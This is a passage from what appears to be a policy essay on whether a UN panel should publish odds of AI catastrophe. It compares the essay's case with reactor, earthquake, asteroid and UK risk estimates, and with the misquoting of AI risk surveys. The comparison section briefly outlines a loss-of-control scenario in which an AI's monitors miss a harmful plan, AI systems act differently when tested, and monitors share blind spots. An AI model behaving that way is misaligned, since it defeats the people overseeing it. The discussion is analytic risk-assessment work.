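Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had regulated reactors since 1975, asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much, or whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team might have underestimated common-cause failures, but it had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

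In a policy statement of 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said that it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, but it kept the method. *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979) allowed the NRC's staff to use the estimates to compare reactor designs, but not as the main basis for a decision. Anyone who compared nuclear power with other risks had to show how wide the uncertainty was. Newspapers mostly reported that the regulator had disowned its safety study.

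Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, while regulators worried mostly about large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not acting on this finding. Rasmussen's team had also expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant, and this one did little. But it had analysed a different reactor design and did not foresee that operators would misread an instrument and turn off pumps they needed.

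The core-melt figure is harder to judge. American reactors had run for very roughly 450 reactor-years by the time of the accident. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt by then was about 2%. At 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the published range, it was about 11%. The accident therefore suggests that the figure was too low, but only weakly. According to Bartel, an NRC study in 1990, with 15 more years of data, got similar results and found the plants somewhat safer than the original had. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, said 40 years later that the frequencies of the accident sequences were "more or less right".

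The study's methods and its ranking of dangers proved more useful than the estimate of total risk that attracted attention. Most of the damage to the study's reputation came from its summary. If the summary had given a wider range and left out the meteor comparison, the reviewers would have had much less to object to.

### One earthquake and two models

At least nine great earthquakes have struck along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, since the year 684, most recently in the 1940s. A government committee of scientists publishes the probability of another within 30 years. In 2013 it gave 60–70%, and by January 2025 the figure had risen to about 80%, because each year without one brought the expected date closer.

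That figure relied on an unusual method, the time-predictable model, which assumes that the more a fault slips in one earthquake, the longer the strain takes to build up again. Historical records of how far the ground rose at Murotsu harbour give a rough measure of the slip. According to *Is it valid to apply time predictable model to the evaluation*, a critical conference abstract, the model's inventors used rises of 1.8 metres in 1707, 1.2 metres in 1854 and 1.15 metres in 1946. Gaps of about 147 and 91 years followed the first two earthquakes. By the same proportion, the gap after 1946 should be about 88 years, so the next earthquake would be due around 2034.

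For other ocean-trench earthquakes, the committee mostly uses only the dates of past events. The gaps along the Nankai Trough since 1361 average 117 years, which would make the next one due around 2063. The effect on the probability is large. If F(t) is the chance that a gap lasts t years or less, and t years have already passed, the chance of an earthquake in the next 30 is

[F(t + 30) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

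The committee's curve is more complicated, but a bell curve approximates the result well. After 79 years, with a standard deviation of 24% of the average gap, an average gap of 88 years gives a probability of about 76%, and an average of 117 years gives about 33%.

In 2013 the committee calculated both figures but could not say which model was scientifically better, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's official overview, *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025). It put the higher figure in the main text because it had used the model behind it in its 2001 evaluation. It put the lower one, 10–30%, in the explanatory notes and did not update it each year. The committee had attached reliability grades to its evaluations since 2003, but it did not grade this one, partly because the model was not established. The Headquarters' *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版）の一部改訂について* (2025) contains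 the 2013 wording.

The Japan Times (2020) carried an investigation by the Chunichi Shimbun, which had obtained minutes of meetings from 2012 and 2013. The minutes record criticism of the figure as "unscientific", and seismologists had asked the government to publish a low figure as well as the high one. The Chunichi Shimbun accused officials of putting disaster budgets ahead of science. The official account mentions only continuity with the 2001 evaluation and the lack of an established model. Both accounts could be partly true, because a committee with no scientific basis for choosing between two models has to choose on some other basis.

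The choice also affected people living far from the Nankai Trough. Takeshi Sagiya, a seismologist at Nagoya University, warned that assumptions like this one could heavily bias the national hazard map. The committee used the time-predictable model for no other earthquake, so differences between Nankai's odds and another region's partly reflected the difference in method.

On 26 September 2025 the committee published two ranges in its main text, 60% to 90% or more from a revised version of the time-predictable model and 20–50% from the earthquake dates alone. It had re-examined the harbour records and now put the standard deviation of the 1707 rise at half a metre. It also acknowledged that experts and members of parliament had objected to the missing lower figure.

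Tokyo Weekender quotes the mayor of Shizuoka calling the two ranges "extremely confusing", and another mayor feared that people would prepare less. JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) warns readers against merging the ranges into a single one of 20–90%, because they come from different models.

Officials advise local governments to tell residents only that the risk is in the highest of three ranks, which begins at 26%. If a number is needed, they advise stressing the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. This guards against false reassurance, the error for which Italy put scientists on trial after the L'Aquila earthquake. The principle is still a policy judgement, but residents can now see it and disagree with it, which was much harder when the lower figure was in the notes.

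The disagreement probably matters less for preparation than the mayors feared. The government's worst case is 298,000 deaths. Even if an earthquake killed a tenth as many and had a 20% chance of striking within 30 years, the expected toll over that period would be about 6,000 people, enough to justify a good deal of spending on sea walls and evacuation towers.

### An asteroid whose odds rose before they vanished

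Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, so their uncertainty comes mostly from the measurements. A telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The asteroid was about 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and astronomers could not rule out a collision with Earth on 22 December 2032 from the early observations. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a formal notice because the estimated chance of impact had passed 1%. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, and the European Space Agency's at 2.8%. By 24 February NASA's estimate had fallen to 0.004%.

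The rise was the most likely thing to happen next, although it looked like worsening news. If the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line, and Earth takes up 1% of that line, the risk of impact is 1%. When new observations rule out a tenth of the line, there is a 90% chance that Earth is in the part that remains and the risk rises to 1.11%. There is a 10% chance that Earth is in the part ruled out and the risk falls to zero. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1%.

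The forecast was likely to rise slightly, with a small chance of falling to zero. An asteroid whose impact probability starts at 1% has about a one in three chance of reaching 3% before astronomers rule it out, so the February peak was not very surprising.

The agencies prepared people for this. The European Space Agency explained in January that the odds of an impact often rise before they drop to zero, and both agencies published new figures as observations came in. Astronomers rated the asteroid 3 out of 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. According to the scale's definition of level 3, further observations will most likely bring the rating down to zero.

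Later observations ruled out any significant risk to Earth in 2032, but the Moon remained inside the shrinking area of uncertainty, and NASA's estimate of a lunar impact rose from 1.7% in late February to about 4% by June 2025. The agencies had not been wrong about Earth. They had told people what to expect, and an event with a 3% chance fails to happen 97% of the time. Some people will still remember the episode as a false alarm, and experiments have tested how such episodes affect a forecaster's credibility.

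### The British register

The UK government publishes odds for dozens of dangers at once, from floods to terrorist attacks, in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. For each danger, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and assign its likelihood to one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or above 25%. The odds cover the next two years for deliberate attacks and the next five for everything else. A catastrophic pandemic is in the 5–25% band.

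These bands suit rare disasters better than the intelligence scales do, because they divide what British analysts call a "remote chance" into three. But the lowest band is still wide, covering risks up to 0.2% over five years, or about 0.04% a year. A $10 billion rule that removed a tenth of the risk of 100 million deaths would break even at 0.008% a year, so it could be worth adopting for one risk in that band and not for another.

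AI itself has no likelihood band. The 2023 register listed it among "chronic" risks, which do their harm gradually, and the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks in July 2025. Officials can estimate the chance of a particular flood in the next five years because a flood has a beginning and a size, but for a slow process such as antimicrobial resistance they would first have to pick an event to represent it. That is a sensible reason to leave gradual risks without a band, but loss of control over AI and mass-casualty misuse could both happen suddenly. The register covers large chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, so it may include some of the danger from AI misuse under another name.

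Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that the underlying assessment is badly suited to AI. It leaves out risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year, as well as emerging risks more than two years away. Some forecasts put the risk from AI well above that threshold, so the two-year limit is the bigger problem. If AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050, but almost all of that risk came after 2032, officials looking two or even five years ahead would find almost nothing to report.

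They also point out that pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations still failed against Covid-19 because planners had not expected people without symptoms to spread the disease. Officials were right to rank a pandemic highly but prepared for too narrow a range of pandemics.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to ask which powers and skills a government would need across many AI scenarios. In their pilot, most ways of setting priorities favoured the same few capabilities, such as joint international action. They consider these results tentative because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves. The approach would help a government decide what to prepare first, but a finance ministry would still want to know how likely the scenarios were before deciding how much to spend.

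### Where AI catastrophe fits

The four cases differ in whether the assessors had a physical theory, past events to learn from, quick feedback, and independence from anyone with a stake in the answer.

| Case | Physical theory | Past events | Quick feedback | Independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor study | Good for equipment, poor for human error | No core melts, but data on many parts | Slow for melts, faster for parts | Weak: the sponsor promoted nuclear power |
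| Nankai Trough | Partial, with two rival models | Nine earthquakes, three with uplift data | Very slow: gaps of about a century | Mixed: scientists on a government committee |
| 2024 YR4 | Excellent | Hardly needed to calculate the path | Days or weeks | Strong: two agencies made separate estimates |
| UK register | Varies by risk | Varies by risk | Regular for common risks, slow for rare ones | Limited: the government assesses risks it has to manage |
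| AI catastrophe | None that gives odds | None, though there are smaller incidents | None for the catastrophe, some for incidents | Fairly good for the UN panel, but companies hold much of the evidence |

In terms of theory, AI is least like the asteroid and most like nuclear reactors before Rasmussen. A panel could try to copy his method by breaking a loss of control into steps, such as an AI system forming a harmful plan, its monitors missing the plan and engineers failing to shut the system down. Developers can measure some of these steps in tests, but the panel would have no equivalent of the decades of data on pumps and valves, and AI systems may behave differently when they detect a test. Failures with a common cause would also be a serious problem. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may have the same blind spot, and multiplying their failure rates could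 greatly understate the risk.

Japan's experience suggests that an honest range might have to be very wide. Its scientists had nine past events and a reasonable idea of the mechanism, yet their two ranges still run from 20% to above 90%. An AI panel has neither, so if it published an error band as narrow as Rasmussen's factor of five, it would deserve the same criticism he got. It could instead do as the committee later did and publish what each of the main rival views of AI implies, without choosing between them.

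The lack of feedback affects credibility as well as accuracy. NASA could publish 3.1% knowing that better observations would probably settle the matter within months. If an AI panel published 3%, the figure might stay there for years or rise steadily, with no observation that could bring it to zero. Readers who had learned from asteroids that alarming odds soon disappear would wrongly expect the same of the panel's figure. The panel would have to say in advance which findings would raise or lower its figure, because nobody could wait for the outcome to judge it.

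Independence is the feature a panel can do the most to improve. The UN panel's members are in a better position than Rasmussen's team because they do not work for a body whose job is to promote AI. But they depend on companies for much of the evidence about the most capable systems, and those companies have as much at stake as the Atomic Energy Commission had. The UN panel and the Safety Report also have overlapping leadership, so they cannot check each other as NASA and the European Space Agency do. A better check would be a second team, with no members in common, that worked from the same evidence and published its own estimate. This would cost little compared with the rest of the work.

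## What happens to a number once it is quoted

A second team could catch mistakes in a panel's estimate, but neither team could control how others quoted it. Journalists and politicians have quoted estimates of AI risk for years, and their quotations show which details they tend to leave out.

### From a survey to the House of Lords

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For one question, respondents had to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

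The result became widely known as a claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of AI killing everyone. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, calls this untrue and names the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those who repeated it. In January 2026, Lord Strasburger cited the survey in a debate in Britain's House of Lords on a moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026).

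| | AI Impacts survey | Popular version | Lord Strasburger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 738 of about 4,271 invited | "AI researchers" | "AI researchers" |
| Assumption | Machines will outdo people at every task | None | Superintelligence |
| Event | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | AI kills everyone | Outcome as bad as extinction |
| Horizon | The long run, with no date | None | None |
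| Share giving at least 10% | 48% | Half | "A majority" |
| Spread | Median 5%, a quarter answered 0% | None | None |

The later versions had some basis. AI Impacts asked a random subset of the same researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more. Lord Strasburger may have had this question in mind. His wording also resembles that of Grace and colleagues, who reported that 38% to 51% of researchers in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A speaker could therefore claim a majority by citing the question with the highest answers.

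Leaving out the spread probably misled listeners most. They heard that a majority gave at least 10%, but not that, on the question everyone was asked, the typical answer was 5% and a quarter of respondents said zero. Leaving out the assumption that such machines will exist also matters, because someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that they ever will, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall risk from them at only 6%.

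Some misquotations make researchers look less worried than they are. In 2023, 48% of those who expected AI to do more good than harm gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Gizmodo reported that roughly half of these optimists gave a "non-zero possibility of human extinction", which implies that the other half gave zero. The organisers randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction, and nearly everyone answered the version they saw. According to AI Impacts, critics noticed that only about a quarter of respondents had answered the version about extinction within 100 years and concluded that most people had skipped the subject.

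Quoting a probability can change the event it refers to, even when the percentage stays the same. Hansard (2026) records that three weeks before Lord Strasburger spoke, Lord Fairfax told a Lords committee that the chief executive of Anthropic had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the outlet there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That description would include a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which could leave almost everyone alive. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, for helping him prepare the speech. A panel's figure might likewise reach legislators through a campaigner's briefing.

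### What counts as a high number

People can interpret a probability differently even when it is quoted accurately. Lina Khan thought a 15% chance of catastrophe made her an optimist, while Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords that even a 1% risk would be "unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry".

According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders hear something closer to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

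Comparisons with other industries help only if the listener knows what the percentage refers to. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors running for 40 years, that gives about an 18% chance of at least one melt. Regulators could tolerate this because, by the study's estimates, most melts would kill nobody, but a headline reading "an 18% chance of a nuclear meltdown" would have terrified readers who didn't know that.

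### How newspapers treated the panel's words

A panel that avoids numbers can still be misquoted. In July 2026, Bengio said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities continue to increase, and he cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters report that quoted his sentence in full under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), which replaced his wording with "may pose".

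*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) went a little further and presented the remark as the "startling conclusion" of the panel's report. The remark came from Bengio's own statement at the launch, not from the text that all 40 members had to agree on.

Neither headline is false, since a harm that science can't rule out is a harm that could happen. But "cannot guarantee" describes the limits of what scientists know, while "could cause" sounds more like a finding about AI. It is hard to say when such a paraphrase becomes a misquotation, but anyone can check whether a newspaper printed 10% when the source gave 1%.

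### The dispute of September 2026

The next round reached a much larger audience. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios reported that his resignation post had over 110 million views.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence.

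Some accounts of Hubinger's estimate dropped its ten-year timeframe or the words "more than". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the timeframe. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the timeframe but dropped "more than". The article's summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept both details, as did Senator Ruben Gallego in a letter published by Capitol Releases.

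Two of these headlines introduced a subtler error by combining "more than 10% chance" with "could". Read literally, they give the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. If that chance were 10%, and such an AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 5%.

Still, articles quoted Hubinger's figure more accurately than the 2022 survey result, probably because he put the number and the time limit in one short sentence. A handful of articles can't prove this, but a panel could easily write its estimates the same way.

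Coxon's claim contained no number, and it changed more when quoted. He had described what AI developers believe, but the headline *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) presented it as his own warning. In China's *Global Times*, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (陈, 2026) quoted him as saying that developers believe AI *will* cause human extinction before 2030.

### Huang's zero

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered in an interview with Jo Ling Kent of CBS News on 18 September that 2030 would not be the end of the world, and put the chance at 0%. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports that he called such predictions irresponsible and not based on science.

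Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that a few weeks earlier Huang had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina takes the 0% as a hardening of his position. That reading may be too strong, since Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that Huang had already dismissed the end of humanity as "complete nonsense" in July.

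Huang's figure is compatible with Hubinger's, since someone could believe that there is no chance of extinction by 2030 and a 10% chance between 2030 and 2036. Journalists made the two seem more contradictory by dropping the date. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), for example, summarised Huang's figure as "a 0% chance" of AI doomsday. Huang clearly does disagree with Hubinger about the longer run, but his 0% covered only the period to 2030.

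### What the UN panel's members said

On 21 September, the day the UN panel published its brief on loss of control, the news agency AFP asked panel members about Coxon's remarks. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes panel member Joelle Barral as answering that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral is also an executive at Google DeepMind, so a critic could question her independence as easily as Huang's. Ressa objected to a debate in which AI either kills everyone or doesn't matter. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and called for a rational discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

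The *Global Times* announced in its headline that UN experts had refuted AI doomsday talk, but none of them is quoted as saying that Coxon was wrong about the danger, or as using the word "apocalyptic". The panel did not treat the unknown odds as reassuring in its own brief.

### Whether an official figure would have helped

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. If the UN panel had already reported this survey, journalists could have asked Huang why he was so much surer than most experts, and Coxon whether "could" meant 1% or 50%. They would also have had separate figures for 2030 and for later dates, which might have kept people from treating Huang's answer as a reply to Hubinger's.

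But each side could have used the same survey. Huang could have said that 0.08% rounds to zero. A campaigner could have said that a 1% chance of 800 million deaths means an expected eight million deaths. At least one editor would surely have left out the scenario and the threshold and reported that the UN saw a 1% chance of AI killing everyone by 2030.

An official figure would probably have improved the questions people asked more than the answers they got. Huang suggested that people who warn of doom have ulterior motives, while others, according to Axios, saw Hubinger's post as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. A panel would be harder to dismiss in this way, but it could still happen because Bengio has publicly put the chance of doom at 20%. The debate was not calm even though the panel gave no odds, and the sentences from Coxon that alarmed so many people contained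 no probability.

### Experiments on trust and credibility

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on whether admitting uncertainty reduces the public's trust, as scientists sometimes worry it will. The 5,780 participants, including those in an experiment on the BBC News website, read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read in words that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was put into words.

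That is encouraging for a panel that wants to publish a range, but the experiments concerned quantities that are in principle measurable, such as how many people had migrated. A range of 1% to 10% for a catastrophe is much wider than the usual margin on a migration statistic, and readers might take it as a sign that the experts know nothing.

A forecaster can also lose credibility when an unlikely event happens. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) gave people predictions about geological hazards in words, numbers or both, then told them that the unlikely outcome had occurred. The forecaster's credibility suffered least when the prediction was purely numerical, whether a single figure or a range. Jenkins and Harris offered a partial explanation in later work on the direction of probability phrases. "Unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that the event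 won't happen, so the forecaster seems wrong if it does, whereas "a small chance" draws attention to the possibility that it will.

For an AI panel, this result matters mostly for smaller events. If an AI-assisted attack killed 50 people after the panel had judged it 10% likely, the panel would be better off having written "10%" than "unlikely". For extinction, the panel's credibility would instead be at risk if years passed without a catastrophe. By the logic of the later work, a "1% chance" could then look like a false alarm, because it draws attention to an event that has not happened.

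### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Some critics worry less about the panel's credibility than about the public being distracted from other problems. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven objects that the AI Impacts survey's scenarios are vague about what the AI can do and when. He calls such notions a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that the different concerns together make a stronger case for care.

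In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about AI's present harms. In three preregistered experiments, 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms, which was greater throughout.

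This supports Grace on public opinion. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can find time to debate both. An official probability might also have a stronger effect than a headline, since ministers would have to respond to it.

### An experiment the panel could run

None of these three studies showed people an official probability of AI catastrophe or tracked a figure as it passed from one person to another. The security officials in Friedman's experiments also read their numbers first-hand. The format might also matter a lot, as it did when members of the public estimated the risk of extinction.

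A panel could test its wording before publishing it. A volunteer would summarise a draft finding in one sentence for someone else, who would summarise that sentence for the next person in the chain. The organisers would count how often the final summary still included the event, the date and the range. If the date survived in 50% of chains with one wording and 60% with another, the panel would need about 400 chains for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could run the test in several languages and include a version without numbers to see whether people pass on a verbal finding more accurately.

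## Government approval and bargaining over a figure

Testing a draft finding on volunteers would achieve little if governments could then rewrite it. Governments can do this at the IPCC, within limits. Neither AI panel gives governments that power, but both depend on states in other ways. Panel members who have to agree on a number may also bargain over it much as diplomats would.

### How governments approve an IPCC summary

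Each of the IPCC's three working groups writes a report of more than 1,000 pages and a summary of about 30 pages for policymakers. Governments accept the full report as a whole, but they approve the summary line by line, discussing and agreeing on every sentence. An IPCC (2024) fact sheet describes this approval process as a dialogue between the scientists who write the reports and the governments that will use them.

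De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the approval session, which usually lasts a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a podium where the authors respond to their requests and suggest new wording. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the hall or in a corridor. Larger disputes go to a contact group, with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

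Some countries have far more influence than others. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, found that an average of 111 governments attended the final approval session of each assessment. Most countries sent a single delegate, who could not be in two contact groups at once. Roughly 30 countries do most of the talking. In the sixth assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the interventions that Hughes counted.

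The IPCC (2013) procedures require the summary to be consistent with the full report, and lead authors advise on whether it is, so they can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. De Pryck writes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it altered a statement without their consent. But they have much less protection against deletions, because a summary can leave out a finding and still be consistent with the report. De Pryck recounts that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice in 2014 and became more cooperative only when the authors threatened to resign.

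In return, the IPCC gets political weight. Its chair told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". People generally expect a government that has approved a finding not to dispute it later in climate negotiations. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who were IPCC authors, argue in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that shielding the process from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy.

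Approval does not bind governments. After approving the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put on record that it did not endorse all the findings. It then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a UN decision to "welcome" the report.

### What governments cut in 2014

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the IPCC's chapter on international climate cooperation, attended the April 2014 session that approved the summary and afterwards wrote to the working group's chairs. In his letter, which appears in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014), he describes how governments removed almost three-quarters of the text on his subject. He also complained that one or two countries could get a sentence removed, because a single objection can halt the whole process (press report reposted by the blog Climate Change Psychology,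 2014). Many of the delegates were also negotiators in the talks that the text assessed, which he called "an irreconcilable conflict of interest".

Carbon Brief quotes him expressing surprise that governments sometimes insisted on changes for purely political reasons. The cuts did not affect the full report. In a follow-up post for Resources, *Understanding the IPCC*, he stressed that he was criticising what happened to one section, not the IPCC as a whole.

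Governments also fought over numbers at that session, including a graph of greenhouse-gas emissions by countries' income group. In written comments that Hughes collected, China objected that the draft concentrated on emissions from 2000 to 2010, when its own had grown quickly, and neglected the longer history. Another commenter, whose comment Hughes thinks reflects the position of developed countries, objected to a sentence that gave those countries much of the responsibility for climate change, pointing out that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. Much of the argument was more about which years and groups of countries to count than about the measurements.

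Governments could fight over an AI figure in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, but only 1% by 2030. A government that wanted a less alarming summary could argue that 2030 is the more relevant date, without challenging any expert's estimate.

### The West Antarctic figure

Scientists can also drop a figure before governments see the draft. For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed IPCC authors and studied the panel's documents to find out why the 2007 assessment gave no figure for rapid ice loss in West Antarctica. In its 2001 assessment, the panel had judged the ice sheet stable until 2100 and had given a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might break up after that. While scientists were drafting the 2007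 assessment, new observations showed that parts of the ice sheet were already losing ice fairly quickly, which the models did not capture. The scientists could not agree on how large the effect might become, so they left it out.

The summary still included a table of sea-level projections, which assumed that the ice sheets would keep flowing at recently observed rates. A note explained that the numbers excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". O'Reilly and colleagues write that many readers paid more attention to the numbers than to this note.

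The authors, not governments, made this decision, and interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The main cause was the new data, but new writing teams and the way the IPCC had divided the subject between chapters made the uncertainty harder to handle. Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, also saw no misconduct in the case, but her *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012) faults the authors for not explaining clearly what had changed since 2001.

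Other scientists working on the same assessment disagreed but still published numbers. For climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, they gave the full range of plausible values with probabilities. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the ice-sheet scientists could have done something similar.

An AI panel could make the same mistake even if it were completely independent of governments. Suppose its members agreed on the odds of a catastrophic cyberattack but not on the odds of loss of control, and published only the cyberattack figure. Many readers would take that figure for the total risk from AI, even with a footnote about the omission.

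### How independent the AI panels are

Governments do not approve either AI panel's report line by line. In the disclaimer to its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that it had "full discretion" over the content. It describes the report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The International AI Safety Report's writers have similar freedom.

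The UN panel's separation from policy was deliberate. According to the UN transcript of the July 2026 launch, Bengio said people who had seen the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to work this way.

The panel also gains speed. In late 2025 the IPCC's member governments again failed to agree on a timetable for their next reports (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Many wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to examine them before approval. An AI panel could not accept such a delay, because its estimates might be out of date within months.

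No government has committed itself to anything the AI panels write. If the UN panel published a 3% risk of catastrophe, a minister could dismiss it as the opinion of 40 individuals, and the panel's own disclaimer would support that description.

States still have some influence over who those individuals are. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, had already warned that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize the panel's role. Two of the 40 members are nonetheless from the United States, and two are from China. All members serve in a personal capacity, but a scientist who depends on a government for a job or a research grant may hesitate to sign a figure that the government would dislike.

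Money is another possible source of pressure. The UN secretariat supports the panel, and Guterres said at the launch that member states do not always pay their UN contributions in full and on time. The panel also lists donors in its report. A government or company that disliked a figure could give less the following year without ever asking for a change.

The panel also includes a company executive, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind. People from industry know things about the most advanced systems that outsiders do not, so excluding them would deprive the panel of that knowledge. How much their interests could affect a figure depends on how the panel reaches it. One member in 40 can barely move a median in most cases, but could block a figure that needed everyone's consent.

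The exclusion of military uses would leave part of the biological risk out of a UN figure. It would also let members lower the figure without disputing any estimate, by arguing that a particular danger is military. The figure might not count, for example, an AI system that a state built for cyberwar and then lost control of.

Governments' reactions could affect later reports too. Bommasani contrasts two American vice presidents at the AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole, while in 2025 JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Harris would probably have welcomed a high official estimate of the risk, and Vance would probably have resented it. A panel that wants both kinds of government to keep reading has a reason to prefer less provocative findings. This doesn't show that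 anyone has softened a finding, but publishing a number would increase the temptation to do so.

### What consensus does to a number

Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel's 40 scientists, who come from different backgrounds, "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim. She said the most contested findings in their preliminary report needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report a floor because it was the minimum on which they all agreed.

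The centre of members' views and the floor they can all accept may be close together for a paragraph of text but far apart for a number. Suppose seven members privately put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The median, or centre, is 3%. But if the panel writes that the risk is "at least" some figure, and every member has to believe the statement, the figure cannot be higher than 0.1%.

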